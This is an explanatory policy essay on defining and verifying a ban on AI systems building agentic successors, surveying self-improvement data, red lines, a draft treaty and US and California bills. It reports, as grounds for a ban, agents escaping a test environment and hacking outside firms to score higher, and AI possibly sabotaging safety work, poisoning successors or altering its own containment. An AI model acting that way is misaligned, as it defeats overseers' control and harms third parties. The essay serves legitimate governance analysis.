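# Could a ban on AI systems building agentic successors be defined and verified?

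## What would the ban forbid, and why is it proposed?

A ban on AI systems building agentic successors would, in its simplest form, forbid any AI system from creating an autonomous AI system. People could still build such systems, and AI could still do other kinds of work. Drafters of bills and treaties have proposed versions of the rule since 2025. In this debate, a successor is an AI system that another AI system helped to make. People disagree about whether it must also be more capable than its maker or replace it.

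That sentence leaves four things to define: the maker, the act, the product and the exemption. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models self-improvement as something a whole research operation does, meaning the AI models together with the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy the next ones. On that view, there may be no single maker to hold responsible. The act is also unclear, since "create" could mean anything from typing a few instructions to running months of training. Defining the product requires deciding how much a system must do unaided before it counts as autonomous.

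The sentence does not mention the exemption, but without one the rule would outlaw much ordinary programming, because programmers now use AI as a tool. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that ran into this problem at an October 2026 event of FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Its members had to list the conditions under which AI-run AI development should go ahead, and they soon realized that they needed to define the term more clearly. It was unclear whether development still counted as AI-run if people did some of the steps, only supplied the hardware, or approved proposals that they could no longer follow.

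### How a model becomes an agent

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers, the weights, and anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. Engineers do not write these numbers by hand. Training sets them: a computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output fell from the desired one, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have shrunk the error, and then does the same thing again on the next example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls AI "grown more than designed", the product of one straightforward step repeated on an enormous amount of computing power. (This is already awkward for any rule whose verb is "design".)

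Developers often then fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually with far less computing power, to make it better at something specific. Running the finished model is called inference, and it does not change the weights.

A model by itself only generates responses. Adding a scaffold turns it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction. The scaffold, also called a harness, is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this arrangement for Codex, the company's coding agent, and ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* follows it through a small job. A user asks for a fix to a bug in a program's login code. The scaffold passes the request to the model along with standing instructions. The model requests certain files, and the scaffold opens them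 and returns the contents. The model then requests the existing tests, one fails, and the model proposes an edit. The scaffold makes the edit and runs the tests again. An automatic style check finds a problem, the model corrects it, the tests pass, and the scaffold saves the change. At each step the model does the reasoning, while the scaffold executes the commands, manages permissions and determines when the loop ends.

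If the job is large, the agent can start subagents, which are further runs of a model, each with its own instructions for part of the task. A subagent may have the same weights as the agent and differ only in the text it starts with.

The simple rule, read literally, forbids two very different ways of creating a new agent. A person or an AI system can change a model's weights, which takes training and can take vast amounts of computing power. Or they can leave the weights as they are and write a prompt, a list of tools and a loop, which takes only text and a little code. Agents do the second all the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes subagents as a routine part of the company's researchers' daily agent use.

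### Recursive self-improvement

The case for a ban comes from an argument the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good left the repetition of this step implicit. A first AI makes a second that is better at AI research, so the third is better still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces a stricter sense of the term to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who reserved it for changes that enlarge a system's capacity to improve. An AI that builds a better translation agent does not meet that stricter definition,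 but it has still created an autonomous AI system.

Whether the loop speeds up depends on how hard the next improvement is to find. Ord starts from a standard equation, $dA/dt = kA^r$, where $A$ is the AI's ability and $dA/dt$ is how fast it grows. If $r$ is below 1, doubling the ability less than doubles its rate of growth, so growth is slower than exponential. If $r$ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If $r$ is above 1, ability reaches infinity at a finite date, although Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes that literally, because some limit would interfere first. Ord then argues that the equation leaves out the time each loop takes. If each generation takes a fixed time to build, ability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the improvements are.

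Estimates of whether the feedback would outrun diminishing returns in practice are rough. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, read the empirical evidence as suggesting that it could. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the dynamics as poorly understood and adds that physical work, such as making better chips, would slow the process.

All this was theory for decades, until Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published figures on its own operations in June 2026. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Favaro and Clark wrote that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. But AI had already taken over a lot of the work.

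By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that people got about four times as much done with the newest model as they would have without AI. Anthropic suspects that this estimate is also somewhat high.

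The research figures are more directly relevant to successors. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of speeding up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. (The multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models and people is more informative than the multiples themselves.) In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and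 written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also tested the models' judgement, which its staff still think is worse than their own. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time, so the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement overall.

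The company sells these models, so it has an interest in the result, and its own model did some of the grading. However, its main rival, OpenAI, reports a broadly similar pattern. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and in the preceding six months more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the June report, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry (Amodei, 2026).

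A ban is hard to draft because AI is gradually taking over the work of building its successors. On these figures, a rule that applied only once AI did all of that work would have prohibited nothing at either company, while a rule that applied to any AI contribution would have made much of their 2026 research illegal.

### Why forbid it?

Supporters of a ban worry most about losing oversight. If AI systems do the research, people see less of it and understand less of what they see. According to Pachocki, for example, OpenAI checks its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out on the way to an answer, and its tests indicate that it can rely on this less and less. Agents also already do things nobody asked for. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test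 environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Those agents were not building successors, but an agent that behaves this way is a poor candidate for running a training programme. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* raises the possibility that AI systems could sabotage safety experiments or poison the training of later models.

This leads to the worry that AI systems could pass their flaws on to their successors. Ord notes that with recursive self-improvement, a single AI with the wrong goals could deliberately corrupt every AI that comes after it. Flaws could also spread unintentionally. Anthropic considers a future in which today's rare misbehaviour compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood. A promise about one system also gives little assurance about its descendants. *Demonstrating Restraint*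 (2026) considers letting an AI help build others only if certain guarantees survive in them, but finds this unattractive because nobody knows how to make behaviour persist across many generations, and a method that could do so would also lock in mistakes.

Another concern is the speed of AI progress. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that governments may not recognize new threats, such as weapons or cyberattacks, until it is too late to prepare. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, said the most worrying case would be one where AI abilities jump every week, or every day, by as much as they now do with a major release.

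Many experts share these fears. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) cites a survey of 25 AI experts, 20 of whom rated the automation of AI research a "severe and urgent" risk. The sample was small, and not everyone agrees. At a July 2025 workshop, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considered both this fear and the view that using AI for research is a mundane extension of existing software tools. IFP thinks the risks are plausible but hard to evaluate with current evidence. OpenAI says an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, which a ban would rule out.

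The three worries call for different remedies. A limit on how fast abilities may grow would address the worry about speed but do little about inherited faults, which can pass between generations even when progress is slow. Real human control over each generation might address the worry about oversight without any ban. Ord's list of possible restrictions ranges from careful monitoring, through speed limits and enforced pauses, to bans on certain approaches. A general ban on AI-made agents is the least targeted of these options, but it appeals because it would stop AI systems from building agentic successors whichever worry turned out to be right.

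The best-known public appeal on the subject stops well short of that. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from late July, has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models. Amodei signed it, as did Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories see "a real risk" that abilities will advance faster than anyone can understand or control, and note that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but leave open whether to use them. IFP complained that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies. A ban on agentic successors could be one of them, but signing the statement did not mean endorsing a ban.

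### Two neighbouring bans

People easily confuse this rule with a ban on superintelligence, which would forbid any system that outdoes humans at nearly everything, even if human engineers had written all of its code. The successor ban would permit that system, as far as its wording goes, but would forbid an agent made by another agent, even a mediocre one that the superintelligence ban would allow.

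A ban on self-replication targets copying, where an AI puts its own weights and scaffold on another machine and starts them running. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that researchers have built a prototype computer virus that spreads with the help of AI models, and this kind of spreading requires no new design. An agent could also train a new model from scratch without copying itself. In its plainest wording, a ban on creating successors would also cover copying, because a running copy is an additional autonomous AI system. A drafter who wants to leave copying to a separate rule has to say that "create" means designing or training something new.

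### Two tests for the rule

Under a ban of this kind, a person must be able to tell in advance whether an act is forbidden, and an outsider must be able to find out that it happened.

An experiment by Conitzer shows how quickly defining and verifying such a ban become difficult. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could in its computing environment, and it did so from that single prompt with no further help. When asked to improve the result, it tried and evaluated a range of changes, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the one that had made it. The act looks forbidden, because an AI did all the development. But the product was a bare language model without a scaffold, so perhaps it was not autonomous, though a few lines of code could change that. It is also unclear whether the maker was the AI, the company running it or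 the person who typed the request. An outsider would find little trace of such a small job beyond the company's own records.

Even large projects may be hard to see. Anthropic says that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that their inputs are general-purpose. It also distinguishes detecting that something has happened from verification, a higher standard that requires giving one party justified confidence that another is following the rule.

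The tests can also conflict. A rule that forbids every AI-made agent is fairly clear in advance, but it makes every subagent a violation that inspectors would have to find. A rule that covers only successors more capable than their makers gives inspectors far fewer events to look for, but the developer may not know beforehand whether a project will fall under it. Pachocki writes that large training runs are experiments and that the people who run them are sometimes surprised by the results.

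## What do the rules proposed so far say?

Nobody has yet proposed exactly the unqualified ban discussed so far. A 2024 statement by scientists comes closest. Later proposals add a list of companies, a threshold of computing power, a licence or a time limit, and one American bill contains no prohibition and provides only for measurement. None of them is in force.

The proposed rules differ on who the maker is, which acts are banned, which products are covered and what is exempt, and small differences in wording greatly change what would be illegal. The wording matters because a legislator who copies it would also copy its gaps. Still, reading some of the proposals this closely is a little unfair, since the scientists were not drafting a statute and most of what the public knows about the newest bills comes from summaries and press reports.

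### The scientists' red lines

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on extreme risks from AI. The resulting statement, whose signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, lists five "red lines" that AI should not cross, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Under the red line on successors, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and the "creation of new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

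The statement's rule covers any AI system, however small and whoever runs it. A system breaks the rule if it could build its successor unaided, even if it never does so. This puts the burden on the people who build and release such systems, though the statement does not name them. An evaluator can at least test for the ability before release, whereas the act itself might happen at any time and go unobserved. But the ability depends on circumstances. A model with access to its own weights, a rented server and an internet connection may be able to copy itself, while the same model in a locked test environment may not.

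The statement covers only AI systems that are at least as capable as their makers. The small language model that Conitzer's AI trained from one prompt would be allowed, because it was far weaker than that AI. But the statement has no scale for comparing capability, and a small model trained for one kind of work can be better than its maker at that work and worse at everything else.

The exemption is the strictest in any of the proposals, since it requires a person both to approve and to assist. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent decides to split the job among five subagents that run on the same weights, so each is a running copy. The programmer may have approved this in a general way by switching the feature on, but did nothing to assist. Taken literally, the line forbids a tool that programmers use every day. The signatories were surely thinking of an AI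 that escapes onto other computers or builds its own replacement, but a statute in their words would still need a clause exempting the programmer's subagents.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, timed for the opening of the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, signed it, urging governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. Its organizers published examples of red lines alongside the call, which does not list any itself. One example would ban the development or deployment of systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

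This permits much more than the longer Beijing wording it resembles. A person can authorize a project without doing any of the work, so a fully automated development programme would comply if a manager approved it. The word "significantly" allows small improvements, and how large a significant one is remains undefined. Most importantly, this version omits the clause about creating new AI systems. AI companies often make their next model by training a fresh set of weights, perhaps with a new design. An AI that did all of this alone would arguably be neither replicating nor improving *itself*. A ban on successors that copied the 2025 example word for word might therefore not cover the usual way of making one.

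It is also unclear whose authorization would count. The engineer who starts the job, the company's board and a government regulator are all human.

Neither text binds anyone. The call's deadline is now weeks away, and governments have not brought any agreement of the kind into force.

### A draft treaty that ignores the maker

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The draft is much more detailed than either list of red lines and takes a different approach to successors.

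The proposed rules rely mainly on compute thresholds, which are limits on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Members would prohibit any run above $10^{24}$ FLOP. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about twenty times that much. A lower limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP would apply to further training of an existing model, so that nobody could train an old model into a much stronger one. Smaller runs, down to $10^{22}$ FLOP, could go ahead under oversight.

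Thresholds alone would not work for long, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Members would have to prohibit research classed as "banned", while "controlled" research could continue under supervision. A new international body would keep the classification up to date.

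The treaty's rules are the same whether a person or an AI does the work. A training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would be illegal whether human engineers wrote every line of code for it or an agent managed it from start to finish. This avoids the hardest parts of defining a successor ban, which are deciding whether the maker was the AI, the company or the person who typed the request, and how much human help would put a system outside the ban. But the treaty forbids a lot that a successor ban would allow, including all frontier training by people. It also allows an AI to build an agent from an existing model with little compute, provided that the method does not count as restricted research.

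The research rules have some of the vagueness that the thresholds avoid. A developer can estimate the FLOP of a planned run before it begins, but under the draft somebody at the international body would have to judge whether a new idea for organizing an agent's memory is research that leads towards superintelligence. No government has adopted the text, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

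### A federal ban with a licence

The plainest prohibition from an American legislator is the Human Control Over AI Act, which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, summarized for CNBC in late September 2026. Stan (2026) reported on the proposal in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* for the technology site The Next Web, which had not seen the bill. Khanna was then still planning to introduce it, so its exact definitions were not public.

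According to the summary, the bill would ban AI models that recursively self-improve. It would also ban models that, on their own, alter their core objectives, their containment or the controls for shutting them down. Both bans would last until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity. The exemption is thus a government licence, which is a clearer answer than "human authorization" to the matter of who may say yes. (Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which MeriTalk dates to 3 September, belongs with the bans on superintelligence.)

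The agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. It would license both training and deployment, set standards for test environments and kill switches, and regulate the advanced chips these companies use. Independent auditors would work inside every frontier developer and report directly to the agency. Khanna told CNBC that he had drawn on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including MIRI, and not on requests from AI executives.

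The summary is unusual in including criminal penalties, but they do not cover every violation of the ban clearly. Employees would face them for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, and so would anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorized system. A company that secretly trained a forbidden model and never released it would have broken the ban, but it is not obvious that anyone there would have committed one of these crimes. That would depend largely on whether running a model inside the company counts as deploying it. The word "knowingly" helps with the problem of surprising training runs, which Pachocki's remark raises. Researchers would not become criminals just because their model turned out to be more capable than they had planned, although they might if they then deployed it.

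Any federal bill still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsor will have to reintroduce it.

### California's caps and pauses

California has gone further, and its proposals show how quickly the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" can change. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations from a state agency that had consulted four outside experts. The release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. It applies the term once an AI can "design its own successor without human input".

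If lawmakers put that phrase into a statute, they would cap something that, on Anthropic's account in June, had not yet happened. Companies could also easily stay outside the cap, since one engineer's contribution to the design would count as human input. The release also calls for transparency into automated AI research, which is much broader and already under way. The recommendations would therefore let the state see automated AI research in general but restrict only its extreme form.

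Observers disagreed on how strict this is. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organization that studies AI law, praising the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement. The governor's office described a power to cap it. Both descriptions may be fair, because an official with that power could set the cap at zero, but nothing would be illegal until someone used the power. The recommendations themselves have no legal force. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation.

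Two state senators have already proposed rules. On 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act with the backing of the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. His office's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* summarizes the bill in one sentence and gives neither a bill number nor a definition. The details come from press accounts, which differ on an important point.

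The San Francisco Focal's *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that sets two limits from the start. It would cap the share of computing power that companies devote to recursive self-improvement, and it would make them wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. The same outlet's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026), published a day later, describes a looser arrangement in which the office could intervene after a finding that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control of their systems. It could then limit frontier research, restrict the use of AI to automate AI research, make developers spend a percentage of their computing on reducing risk, or delay the internal use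 of new models.

On the earlier account, a company that exceeded its cap would be breaking the law as soon as the limits took effect, while on the later one it could keep exceeding the cap until the office acted. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* uses the phrase "speed limits" for the bill, which fits either account.

Both accounts include monthly reports on how developers use their computing power. The reports would separate safety work from work that advances capabilities, and independent evaluators would check them. The two kinds of work could be hard to separate. For example, Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one was safety research, but a method that trains strong models well from poor supervision might also make them more capable.

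A cap on a share is an unusual prohibition because it makes no single act illegal. The press accounts give no figure, but if the cap were 20%, a company with 100,000 chips could use 20,000 of them for AI-run development of its next model. If it doubled its chips, it could double that work as well. The drafter still has to settle which work counts towards the share, and a regulator has to find a way to measure it. The bill does avoid the need to decide whether each project is permitted at all.

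The waiting period is closer to an ordinary rule of conduct, since it applies to a particular model and a particular use. But somebody has to decide when the period starts. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training, and these can be useful long before training ends. They also fine-tune finished models into new versions. If every version counted as new, the wait might never end. A company could do much of its work with earlier saved copies if only the final release counted. "Train others" also needs a definition, because a model can write another model's training code, produce its practice tasks or grade its answers, which are very different degrees of involvement.

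The bill would apply to the five developers that are moving fastest, but Becker did not name them. Naming them, or giving a clear test for identifying them, would spare other developers from working out whether they are covered. "Moving fastest" is too vague a test, because a company near the boundary would need to know how the state measures speed and whether it could become one of the five halfway through a project.

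KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that Jerry McNerney, another Democratic state senator, has proposed a package that combines a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI with human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. One of the measures would have outside evaluators continuously oversee AI development, under a framework that an earlier McNerney bill created. The San Francisco Focal reports that the moratorium would pause the development of recursive self-improvement "technology", but gives no length for the pause.

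"Technology" is hard to define here because there may be no separate technology to pause. The Claude model that speeds up training code is a general coding model, like the models that fix login bugs, so a moratorium on it would also stop ordinary software work. If the moratorium covered only one use, the drafter would have to describe that use, which is the original problem again.

Descriptions of the California measures define their central term, recursive self-improvement, inconsistently. The San Francisco Focal explained it on 7 December as AI systems building more capable successors, and the next day as AI that can improve itself without human intervention. These are journalists' explanations, not statutory language, but a court applying them would reach opposite results on a project in which agents do nine tenths of the work on a stronger model and engineers do the rest. The project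 would count as recursive self-improvement only under the first explanation.

Neither senator's bill will take effect soon. California's constitution normally requires committees to wait 30 days before acting on a new bill. Legislators also often rewrite their bills before a vote. A statute passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, unless two thirds of each house voted to treat it as urgent.

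### Measuring without forbidding

A bill in the House of Representatives would require much less. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act in response to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, describes three duties and powers, all for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other federal evaluators. It describes no limit on what a developer may build.

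CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems research and develop later models on their own. Federal tests before a model's release would have to examine this ability directly. Evaluators could also ask developers for their internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work is done without human review and an explanation of how the company made them. These estimates are the most useful item for a future ban because a company could use its own records to compute the share of code changes that no person reviewed, whereas nobody can yet measure "without human input."

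The bill would provide only limited information, because it works through testing agreements between the government and developers, and its sponsors describe a power to *request* figures. A company without an agreement would seem to be outside it. A vague definition would do less harm in this bill than in Khanna's. If CAISI's definition of autonomous research is slightly wrong, it publishes a misleading trend and can correct it, whereas a company could lose its licence over the same mistake in Khanna's bill. The bill is pending and, like Khanna's, would lapse if not enacted before the present Congress ends.

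| Proposal | Maker | Act | Product | Exemption | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement (March 2024) | Any AI system | Being able to copy or improve itself | Copies, and new systems of similar or greater ability | Explicit human approval and assistance | None | Non-binding statement |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, example (September 2025) | Any AI system | Being capable of replicating or significantly improving itself | Copies and significantly better versions | Explicit human authorization | None specified | Non-binding appeal |
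| Scher and colleagues (November 2025) | Anyone, human or AI | Training above a compute threshold; banned research | Any large model | Smaller runs and controlled research, under oversight | Left to members' laws | Researchers' draft |
| Human Control Over AI Act (September 2026) | The model itself | Recursive self-improvement; changing its own objectives or controls | An improved or altered model | Approval by a federal agency, once guardrails exist | Criminal, for disabling safeguards or knowingly deploying an unauthorized system | Planned bill at the end of September |
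| Newsom recommendations (November 2026) | An AI model | Designing a successor without human input | Its own successor | Work within the cap | None specified for the cap | Recommendation to lawmakers |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (December 2026) | AI systems at five developers | Self-improvement work above a share of computing; using new models too soon to train others | More capable successors | Work within the cap or after the wait | None in press accounts | Introduced in California |
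| McNerney moratorium (December 2026) | AI that improves itself | Developing such AI | Not defined in press accounts | None in press accounts | None in press accounts | Introduced in California |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (2026) | AI systems | Nothing forbidden | Later AI models | Not needed | None | Introduced in the House |

### Would they cover an everyday agent?

The programmer's five subagents could be prohibited only under the scientists' wording. Starting them involves no training, so the draft treaty's thresholds do not apply. They have the same weights as the agent that started them, so it is hard to call any one of them a more capable successor, and the Becker bill would probably not cover them either. However, a team of subagents can often finish a job that a single agent cannot. If "system" means the whole team, then an agent that organizes a better team has built a more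 capable system without changing any weights.

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold is a harder case. For example, it might give itself a better memory and then complete longer tasks. The Beijing statement covers this as self-improvement, and the 2025 example covers it if the gain is significant. A cap on computing power would hardly restrict it, since editing a few files takes almost no computing. Khanna's ban could apply fully to some scaffold edits and not to others. The scaffold contains the list of commands the agent may run without asking, and an agent that lengthens this list has changed its own containment, even if it has become no more capable. Of these proposals, only Khanna's summary singles out that kind of change, which a rule limited to successors would not cover.

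As far as their published descriptions show, Khanna's and Becker's bills concentrate on a handful of companies. Newsom's recommendations include baseline safety standards for every AI company and a separate cap on recursive self-improvement, but the governor's release does not specify which companies the cap would cover. A small firm could download an open model, one whose weights anyone can copy, and tell an AI to fine-tune it into an agent that works unsupervised for days. An AI would then have made an autonomous AI system, but the firm is not among Khanna's four companies or, presumably, Becker's five, and its training run could be far below $10^{23}$ FLOP. The Beijing statement would cover the new agent if it were about as capable as the one that made it, but none of the bills clearly would.

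## Which acts count as designing an AI agent?

Many acts might be called designing an AI agent, and seven of them make a good test of any definition. An AI may start subagents for a programmer, write the prompt and tool list of a new agent, or rewrite its own scaffold. It may also fine-tune an open model to act autonomously, make training data for a run that people manage, or invent a training method that people then use. In the most automated case, it may run the whole development of a new model.

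These acts differ in what they change (text, software or weights), how long the result lasts, how much computing they take, how much ability they can add and what trace they leave. The computing figures below are rough. They use the usual approximation that running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token (a fragment of a word) it reads or writes, and that training takes about 6. They also assume that the AI doing the work uses 100 billion weights at a time, which is a guess because the leading companies do not publish their models' sizes.

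### Starting and specifying agents

Starting a subagent changes only text. The agent writes an instruction, for example to find every place where a program checks a password, and the subagent stops running once it has reported back. If five subagents handle a million tokens between them, they use about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP. Fifty thousand such jobs would reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, the lowest training threshold in the MIRI draft treaty. Only the finished work and a log remain afterward, with the log kept on the user's machine or by the company that runs the model.

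Whether subagents add ability depends on how the agent uses them. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that setting several agents on one problem and keeping the best answer only achieves sooner what the best agent could have achieved alone. Letting the agents vote might achieve more than that, provided that they don't all get stuck on the same problems. However, the argument does not cover dividing up a job that is too long for one run of a model to keep track of, which is how subagents are often used.

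The practice is also ordinary. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that runs on OpenAI's Codex software. Several agents write and test small programs in separate workspaces, and another agent inspects their solutions and revises the answers. A ban on every AI-made agent would plausibly outlaw this puzzle-solving program.

Writing the prompt and tool list for a new agent is nearly as common. Since 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has let users describe a helper in a sentence or two and have Claude write its definition. The result is a short text file with a name, some instructions and the tools the helper may use. Writing a thousand tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP, which a modern AI chip can do in half a second. Unlike a subagent's run, the file stays in the project's folder after the task ends, so anyone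 who copies the folder also gets the helper.

The helper usually has the same weights as the AI that specified it, so its extra ability comes from better instructions or from tools that its maker lacked. Researchers have taken this much further, in work that *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) traces back to Meta Agent Search, in which one agent invents others. The inventing agent writes each new agent as a program, drawing on an archive of earlier discoveries, and does not itself change. In everyday English, this is one AI designing another, while "designing" hardly describes training. A ban on "designing" agents therefore applies most clearly to writing an agent's code or instructions, even when that takes half a second.

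### Rewriting the scaffold

An agent that rewrites its own scaffold changes software but not the model's weights. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) counts prompts, memory, tools, control logic and sometimes the agent's own source code as parts of a coding agent's scaffold. Many scaffold edits are trivial, but others matter as much as a new model would.

The clearest measurements of how much a model's setup affects its performance come from ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize. It puts an AI into small video games without telling it the rules or the goal. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a baseline set by human players. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The model was the same in both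 setups. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that ARC Prize confirmed the perfect score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gained more from its own adapted setup, rising from 49.8% to 97.5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why an earlier model scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in an adapted one. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so the model can still use them. It also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, and used 49% fewer tokens on the games both setups solved. A rule that tracked computing use would have shown a decrease while the score rose by 37 points.

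OpenAI's engineers built that setup, so this is not a case of an AI improving itself. One could also object, with some reason, that the adapted setup only stops suppressing what the model can already do. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor scores on the games, given that the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, and that enabling two memory settings tripled its score. But a ban concerns what a running system can do, and an agent with access to its own configuration could change two settings as easily as an engineer could.

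More elaborate scaffolds have produced larger score gains. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35% with its weights unchanged, although the second figure partly reflects rerunning low-scoring games with more reasoning and keeping the better score. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source scaffold, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with that scaffold and 30.16% without it.

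Models also extend their own scaffolds. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a place to run code, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrols, and a fourth to check its predictions against what it saw. In Frieder's system, each agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which remain available after the model's working memory fills up and is cleared. The system scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours, without training any weights on the test games. It is hard to say when taking notes becomes rewriting a scaffold. Memory is on the survey's list of scaffold parts, and a file of notes is memory, so under a literal reading an agent would be modifying itself whenever it wrote something down to use later.

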